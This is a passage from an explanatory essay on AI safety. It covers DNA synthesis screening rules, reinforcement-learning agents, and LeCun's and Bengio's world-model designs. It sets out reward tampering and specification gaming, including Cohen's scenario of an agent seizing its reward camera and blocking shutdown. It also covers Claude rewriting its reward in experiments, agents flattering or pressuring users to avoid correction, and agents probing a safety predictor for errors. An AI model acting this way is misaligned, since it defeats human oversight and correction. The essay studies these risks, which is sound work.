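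Screening can also fail because some companies don't take part. ChinaTalk warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the system for everyone. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets the more modest goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which suppliers don't screen would have almost no chance of being caught.

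This is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That may be hard to combine with official certification, since buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could presumably find out too.

### Why screening loses business

Suppose two companies make equally good DNA, but only one screens orders for dangerous sequences. That company pays for software and staff, and it sometimes delays an order to ask what the sequence is for. Nearly all customers are harmless and gain nothing from the check, so they have a reason to prefer the cheaper, faster rival. Customers who want to misuse the DNA have an even stronger reason to go there, so the company that screens may lose sales without preventing an attack.

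The benefit of screening goes to the public, who take no part in the sale. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis which estimated that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Even if the estimate is right, the company spends the £1 and gets very little of the £3.50.

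Free software has lowered the cost of screening, and many of the large DNA companies screen anyway, so the pressure not to screen is not overwhelming. Those companies would gain from a rule that made their rivals screen too. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. Supporting it is easier for the AI executives because, as ChinaTalk points out, the cost falls mainly on the DNA companies.

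RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory rules. As of late 2026, the UK has voluntary guidance, the US relies on funding conditions, and the EU is debating a mandate.

### The rules in late 2026

The UK published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it keeps a cost advantage over those that screen. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law, but relied on unnamed sources.

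The US announced a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 to replace a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that such software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

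The policy gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen. A supplier gains from certification if its profit on federally funded orders exceeds the cost of screening plus the profit from any private customers it loses. The policy gives suppliers with only private customers almost no reason to join.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticism from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the 50-letter minimum leaves short pieces unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that laboratories can modify existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry it out.

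A law covering the whole market would remove the advantage of not screening, at least among suppliers the US can reach. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced such a bill in January 2026, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would require suppliers to screen orders, check customers, undergo audits, and support a system for detecting split orders without exposing customers' private data. Fines could reach $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version.

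The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would impose screening and reporting duties across the EU for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*, so it was still far from becoming law.

Even strict American and European laws would not cover suppliers in other countries, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the US could make screening a condition of selling to American customers, so that foreign companies would adopt it without a treaty. But this would put no pressure on companies that have no American customers.

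## Agents that learn by trial and error

Evo 2 has practically no goals, and a Q-learner that sets prices has a single narrow goal in a small market. Some researchers want to use reinforcement learning to build agents that pursue goals over long periods and in many kinds of situations, and they expect this to lead to superintelligence. Such an agent could become very good at pursuing something its developers didn't intend, possibly including control over its own reward.

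### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability P, an estimate of how promising the move is. It also produces a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). Before training, both outputs are practically random.

To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through hundreds of possible continuations and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. At each step of the search it follows the move with the highest score:

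score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose N = 100 and c = 1.5. The network assigns P = 0.6 to move A, which the search has tried 80 times with an average value of 0.10. It assigns P = 0.1 to move B, which the search has tried 5 times with an average value of 0.30. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.55, so the search tries B next.

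After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probability for each move is closer to the share of the search that move received, and v is closer to the actual result. The network plays better with the search than alone, so its training targets always come from a stronger player. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the process requires no human examples.

This works partly because AlphaZero has the rules of chess and can simulate any move perfectly. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher interviewed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, points out that an agent in the real world would have no such simulator and would have to learn what its actions do. AlphaZero's reward also matches what its developers want, because the goal of chess is to win.

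### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to use this kind of learning outside simulations. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out. Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

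Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continually from long streams of experience. They say LLMs usually carry little over from one conversation to the next. A health agent connected to someone's watch could track their sleep and exercise for months and change its advice as it learned what worked. It could also accept a short-term setback for a later benefit, as AlphaZero does when it sacrifices a piece.

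Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. By contrast, when developers train an LLM on human preferences, a person typically rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, rather than from an expert who reads the recipe and approves of it. Other grounded rewards could include heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

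No single signal captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines signals and changes with the user's feedback. They imagine a neural network doing this, but a simple version for the goal "improve my fitness" might be

reward = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps walked − w₃ × resting heart rate.

The agent learns to increase this reward. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied they are, and a second process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to increase satisfaction. If the agent keeps urging a user with a bad knee to walk further, the user complains and w₂ falls. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of feedback could steer a large amount of learning this way.

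Silver and Sutton accept that some risks would grow. People have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for months. They also think agents could find more efficient ways to reason than human language, which would make the agents harder to interpret.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* dates the company's registration to November 2025 and quotes its aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. This proposal goes further than the 2025 paper, which allows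 an agent to use an LLM while it plans.

Sovereign AI, a UK government fund, has invested in the company. Google Cloud is its infrastructure partner and will supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September 2026, investors valued the company at $5 billion, and it had hired six people as additional "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Public information mostly covers the company's aims, money and staff, so it is hard to judge whether its method works or how closely it will follow the paper's ideas about feedback. However, a regulator can easily find a project that trains on a large cloud provider's chips.

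### Two early failures

The boat race that illustrated specification gaming took place in a video game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's researchers wanted an agent that would race well. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, so they used the score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. OpenAI reported in 2016 that the agent scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

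An agent can learn the wrong goal even when, unlike in CoastRunners, the researchers reward the right thing. Langosco and co-authors showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent earned its reward by touching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

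This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training rewarded the right behaviour. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal. The failure became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position was the problem. An inspector who tested the original agent only on levels like those in training would have found nothing wrong.

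Cohen expects more advanced agents to make this mistake less often. If an agent still receives rewards after the coin moves, it can try going right, earn nothing and change its behaviour. This is a point in favour of Silver and Sutton's continual learners, at least where the first mistake does little harm.

### The box and the camera

Cohen is much less optimistic about what else an advanced agent might discover. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that the goal is the reward itself, and they argue that no observation can prove this conclusion wrong. Cohen explains this in the interview with a thought experiment.

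In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always truthfully measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. This removes the problem in CoastRunners, because the number on the box is exactly what people want to increase.

1. Nobody knows how to write "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions. The agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on.
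2. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could equal the number on the box, or it could equal the number that the camera sees.
3. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera.
4. The reward matches the paper, which rules out the box.
5. The agent now earns the most by making sure that the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible. People would object and switch it off, so the best plan also prevents them from interfering.
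6. There is always more to do. Extra energy and defences might raise the chance of keeping the reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that a secured camera would earn 1, and that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p. A test lasting k steps earns nothing, so it costs 0.6k. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 in each of the T steps that follow. Testing therefore pays when

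p × 0.4 × T > 0.6 × k, or T > 1.5k/p.

With k = 10 and p = 0.1, the agent has to plan more than 150 steps ahead. If p is one in a billion, it has to plan 15 billion steps ahead. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of securing the camera.)

Developers might try to teach the agent that numbers on paper don't count, for example by holding up false numbers to the camera and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the camera sees when nobody has pressed the button, which would fit that experience just as well. Developers might also use other advanced agents as guards. Cohen replies that a guard with the same kind of goal would have no reason to refuse if the agent offered to secure the guard's reward too.

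He also doubts that weaker agents would give much warning. An agent that can't stop people from switching it off has little to gain from an obvious attempt to seize its reward. If he is right, an inspector could learn very little about what a stronger agent would do from years of good behaviour by weaker ones.

### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions, and the argument is only as strong as the weakest of them.

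| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could | An agent with a narrow task may do well without any such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests hypotheses when the information is worth the cost | Developers could deliberately build an agent that doesn't, and Cohen has designed one in theory |
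| It doesn't start out treating the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth |
| Tests are cheap | For an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, any test uses up too much of the time that counts |
| Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed room may have no way to affect the outside world |
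| A far more capable agent would beat people in a contest that it is possible to win | Cohen sees little room for doubt here |

One of Cohen's proposed remedies is to seal an agent in a room with a human operator and have it maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens. The agent could still flatter or deceive the operator, but it would have no reason to influence what happens afterwards. Another is to build a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any model it considers plausible, and so avoids drastic, untried actions.

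These remedies make agents much less useful. The sealed agent can achieve things only through what one person understands, and an agent with a short horizon can't pursue the months-long goals that Silver and Sutton have in mind. Developers may therefore be reluctant to adopt the remedies voluntarily. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether laws could ensure that nobody deploys dangerous agents. He and others later developed this idea into a proposed ban.

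### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks that arguments like Cohen's misunderstand what reward does. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent during training but usually doesn't become its main goal. The essay is mostly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest case,

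change in the network = α × R × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely),

where α is again the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. R only sets the size and sign of the adjustment. The network doesn't have to receive R as an input, and it may contain nothing that represents R.

Turner imagines a developer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot might later learn that the button changes the robot's network. If it then pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press it again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot whose goal is to put rubbish in bins therefore has good reason to leave the button alone.

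One reply is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it will produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything correlated with reward. The CoinRun agent, which learned to go right, supports his view. He also cites evolution, which selected people for the number of descendants they leave, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen thinks this comparison underrates RL, because evolution is slow and works only through trials in the real world. An RL system with a good world model could also train on imagined situations, so it could prepare for something like contraception before encountering it.

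Cohen's main reply is that a very capable agent will have to learn new goals while operating. If developers give it a series of unfamiliar video games, it can succeed only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. The score reaches the agent through a physical channel, and the agent can interfere with that channel whether or not anyone calls the score a reward.

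The disagreement depends largely on how future agents will work. Turner's case is strongest for a network that finishes training and then acts without any further signal about its goal. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning from reward for as long as they operate. They also suggest a world model that predicts reward, so that the agent can search for the plans with the highest predicted reward. Turner expects his main lessons to hold for many planning systems, including ones that search roughly as AlphaZero does. But he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by explicitly maximising reward, would seize control of its reward. He suggests that the important factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts. His objection therefore applies less strongly to the agents that Silver and Sutton describe than to most of the systems that existed when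 he wrote.

Recent evidence comes mostly from LLMs further trained with RL. In a later essay, *Reward still is not the optimization target*, Turner says that these models often game specifications, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He distinguishes this from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, which seems to be much rarer. In the experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that RL-trained language-model agents appeared to be driven by how they would be scored.

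It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour, or even its chain of thought, whether it has made reward its goal. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, or may be repeating what it has read about AI. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because an LLM has already learned about reward before RL begins, and training can then reinforce thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a system that tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time.

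A superlearner with no pre-training would start without the concept of reward, so Turner's original argument applies better to it than to an LLM. But it would also start without human values, so lacking the concept of reward doesn't make it safer overall.

### Correcting the reward through feedback

Silver and Sutton propose correcting a bad reward function over time. If people showed concern about an agent that maximises paperclips, for example, its reward function could change well before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

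Steven Byrnes disagrees in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He is mainly concerned with future systems in which RL plays a much more central and powerful role, which he says are also the systems Silver and Sutton have in mind. He expects developers to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's existing reasoning model o3 by ordinary debugging, because they can train a model to treat lying as bad in the same way that they train it to treat a correct maths answer as good.

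Suppose such an agent pursues targets for sleep, steps and heart rate, and the user's complaints change the weight given to each from outside. A plan that keeps the user from complaining then does better by the current weights, because it protects them from change. Silver and Sutton also mention making the user's feedback the agent's overall objective. The agent would then have no reason to resist correction, but it would have a reason to obtain good reports by flattering the user, pressuring them or taking over the device that records the reports.

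User feedback would probably correct a fitness assistant, because users notice bad advice and the assistant can do little to hide it. Feedback is least reliable for the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build, because those agents could be better at influencing users than users are at judging them.

Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow AI's progress, since an agent that learns from drug trials has to wait for the results. That delay would give people more time to notice problems. But Sequoia describes Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation, and AlphaZero played tens of millions of simulated chess games within hours.

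## World models with and without a planner: LeCun's and Bengio's designs

Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn what to do from its rewards. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, instead centre their designs on a world model. In LeCun's design, a planner uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Bengio's system would answer questions but not choose actions. Both say that the design itself would make the system safe. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts them with LLMs, which rely on fine-tuning for safety.

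### LeCun's modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides an agent into parts with separate jobs.

- The perception module turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The intrinsic cost gives each state a number for how bad it is, which LeCun compares to pain or hunger. Its designers fix it in advance, and neither training nor outside interference may change it.
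- The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs, so the agent can allow for consequences beyond the end of its plan.
- The actor proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest total cost.

A configurator sets up the other modules for each task. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where the IC terms are the fixed costs, the TC terms are the critic's predictions, and the weights u and v set how much each one counts. The total cost of a plan is the sum of C(s) over all the states that the world model predicts. The agent takes the first action of the cheapest plan, looks at the result and plans again.

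LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI. A guardrail is a cost term that penalizes dangerous states. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot tea across a room where a child is playing. Its task cost is the distance left to the table after each of three moves, in metres. A guardrail adds 5 if the robot comes within half a metre of the child. (The numbers are invented.)

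| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the child | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Go round the sofa | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 0 | 18 |

The guardrail makes the robot go around the sofa instead of straight past the child. This is an advantage over learning by trial and error, because the robot doesn't have to scald anyone to learn to take this route.

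But the guardrail works only if its weight is large enough. If the weight is u, the direct route has a cost of 6 + 5u, so the robot takes that route whenever u is below 0.6. In LeCun's design the configurator adjusts these weights from task to task, so the guardrail's influence can change even though the guardrail itself is fixed.

Planning is also slow, so LeCun lets the agent act without it. A separate network learns to imitate the planner's choices and then produces actions directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost. The agent doesn't check these actions against the guardrail, so the robot relies only on learned behavior to avoid children, which may fail in an unfamiliar room.

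### V-JEPA 2

LeCun wants to build the world model with a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA compresses a video into a representation, a set of numbers that describe what is in it, and predicts that representation instead of the pixels. The representation can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, which a network that predicts every pixel has to guess.

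In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested the idea at Meta. They hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the representation of the missing parts. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated remotely, without rewards or labels for success or failure.

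To give the robot a task, the researchers showed it a photo of the desired result. The planner then looked for the actions that minimised

cost = |predicted representation after the actions − representation of the photo|.

They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

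| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks were short, and for picking and placing, the researchers supplied photos of the intermediate stages. They also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, and prediction errors build up over longer plans. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights the same experiment as a demonstration of robot planning without task-specific training. According to Transformer, such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

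The experiment did not test LeCun's safety claim, because the planner minimized only the distance from the goal photo. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris the next month. The encyclopaedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says nobody expects the company to have a product to sell for around five years. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial control and healthcare among the intended uses. The website doesn't explain who would write the guardrails or how the company would test them.

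### Does the cost measure what people meant?

A robot can measure its distance from a child fairly easily, but "do no harm" is much harder to turn into a number. LeCun suggests an agent's cost could be low when it perceives joy in people nearby and high when it perceives pain.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) tries to work out how an engineer might do this. He imagines people scoring clips from the robot's camera for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict these scores, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then describes an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin. They are delirious and thank it constantly, so the scores are excellent. This would be specification gaming with a cost in place of a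 reward.

Byrnes also objects to the drives LeCun lists alongside the kind ones, because of instrumental convergence. An agent driven to avoid hunger, meaning a low battery, does better if nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious agent does better if nobody can keep it from interesting things. Removing these drives might not help much, because curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell raise the same problem.

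LeCun answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2019 online debate with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for remarking that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour they hadn't foreseen.

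This is a reasonable account of how engineers make most machines safe, and it would probably work for a tea-carrying robot. It is less convincing for an agent that can plan ways to evade its engineers' control, because that agent would have the same reason to prevent corrections as Silver and Sutton's agent has to prevent complaints.

Byrnes does see one advantage in LeCun's kind of design. Unlike an LLM, it has a separate world model and critic with known functions, so researchers know where to look for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. If they could interpret the critic well enough, they might be able to correct the agent's motivation without a perfect intrinsic cost.

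### When the planner finds a mistake

Even a well-chosen cost depends on the world model's predictions. If the world model leaves out the child, the guardrail adds nothing to the cost of the direct route, and that route scores best.

A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it compares many plans. Suppose each plan has a probability ε of containing an error that makes something dangerous look safe and cheap. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N plans contains such an error is

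1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 8% for 80 plans and 55% for 800, the number V-JEPA 2 compared in each round of its search. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may well be the one with the error. A better search can therefore make the agent less safe if the world model doesn't improve too.

Byrnes makes the same point about the critic and the network that scores happiness. An agent able to invent new technology would consider plans unlike anything in its experience, and its search would favour those that either network wrongly rated as excellent. Developers could penalise unfamiliar plans, which would make the agent more like Cohen's pessimistic one. Byrnes finds this promising but expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and do research.

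A commenter on the post pointed out that LeCun's cost module reads the world model's representation rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one of the problems but would create others. People would have to label states in a representation they can't read. The representation would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed frozen.

### Scientist AI

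Bengio's design removes the actor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting on it. Its world model proposes theories that might explain the data and weights them by probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

One use is as a check on AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause harm:

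P(harm) = the sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true).

Suppose an agent asks to delete a hospital's old backup files. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 70% | 0.1% |
| Staff will need a few of them | 25% | 2% |
| They are the only copy of some patients' records | 5% | 60% |

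The total is 0.0007 + 0.005 + 0.03, or about 3.6%. If the hospital has set a limit of 1%, the system blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, refine this check by comparing the action with doing nothing. Their system withholds its answer when

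log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it abstains > α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)) and people choose α. If leaving the files alone carries a 0.1% risk, the difference is 3.6. If the files are also a security hazard and keeping them carries a 3% risk, the difference is only 0.2. With α = 1, the guardrail would stop the deletion in the first case and allow it in the second.

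The design in the 2026 paper relies on two features of training to keep the predictor from developing goals. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from claims. When an LLM trains on a story in which a robot begs to stay switched on, it learns to produce similar text. Scientist AI would record that someone wrote those words and try to explain why. The second, consequence invariance, means that training doesn't reward, select or penalise the predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecast that starts a panic gets the same credit as one that prevents a panic if the data support both equally well.

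Scientist AI is a borderline case of a non-LLM system, since much of its data would be human text and its theories would be expressed in sentences. Overseers could read those theories, whereas V-JEPA 2 gives them nothing to read. But a network might also encode beliefs that it can't express in words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved this problem.

### Answers that change the world

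An accurate prediction can still cause harm. Suppose Scientist AI gives a bank a 5% chance of failing. Customers stay calm, and the chance is 5%. If it had given 90% instead, they would have withdrawn their money, and the chance would have been 90%. Either prediction would be accurate once people had heard it, but the second would make the bank more likely to fail.

The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in an imagined world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes any advantage from steering events, but it makes the answer less useful for deciding what to do in the real world. In the 2026 version, the predictor can account for the effects of its own answer, and separate code chooses between self-fulfilling answers. Someone still has to set the criteria for that choice, but people can audit them.

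### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with enough access to a predictor can write a program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. This program does the same job as the actor in LeCun's design. Turning a predictor into a planner can take little extra work. Researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on internet video, which gave it no goal, then turned it into a planner using 62 hours of robot video and a search procedure that ran on a single graphics card.

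Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Managed access could limit both, but it would have the same weaknesses as it does for biological models.

An agent could also exploit a predictor meant to check it. If the agent proposes thousands of actions, it may find one that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, just as LeCun's planner may find an error in its own world model. Bengio's design has the advantage that the predictor is separate from the agent and has no stake in its success. The predictor can also refuse when it is uncertain. But the 2026 paper leaves defences against adversarial questions to future work.

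The checker also needs an adequate model of people. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that many harms from AI are social, so a model of physics alone can't serve as a guardrail. A system that has learned how cups fall may not have learned that an email could ruin someone's career. Worden believes that Bengio means to include the social world, and that is easier for a system that learns from text than for one that learns from video.

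### Why companies prefer agents

Companies can usually charge more for finished work than for a forecast. AP quotes Fei-Fei Li of World Labs: "A robot that can plan is a robot that can work." She says the entire industry is racing to build one first.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is a compromise, because the company keeps its agent and adds a check. But the check takes computing time and its false alarms delay customers, so AI companies have much the same reason to skip it as DNA companies have to skip screening. Bengio has also co-authored a proposal to prohibit some long-term planning agents, and a prohibition would not depend on companies volunteering.

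### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit based in Montréal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero had about 30 staff in February 2026. It has raised more than $35 million, compared with the $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised in its first round.

Its main result so far is the mathematical safety argument in the July 2026 paper, which gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

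P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a plot needed 20 of them, and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But errors can share a cause, so a predictor that is wrong about one family of toxins might give all 20 together. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training gives no direct signal that favours harm, though it could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. They have not measured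 R or C for a working system. The limit also defines danger by what the data support, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal.

Much of the system remains to be built. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. In the experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page, existing LLMs could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This result may be relevant to whether a model can tell training from use, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

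LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions. If LawZero succeeds, the safety of the resulting system will depend on both the predictor and the code around it, and the paper's argument does not cover that code.

### Surveillance, robots and weapons

Public debate about world models has focused more on what governments and companies might do with them than on hidden goals. In The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*, Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, says that many US lawmakers don't know what a world model is. He warns that systems able to analyse the physical world could greatly strengthen surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he thinks they need different rules on privacy, jobs and national security.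 He also fears that the US could develop the models but lack the supply chains to build robots.

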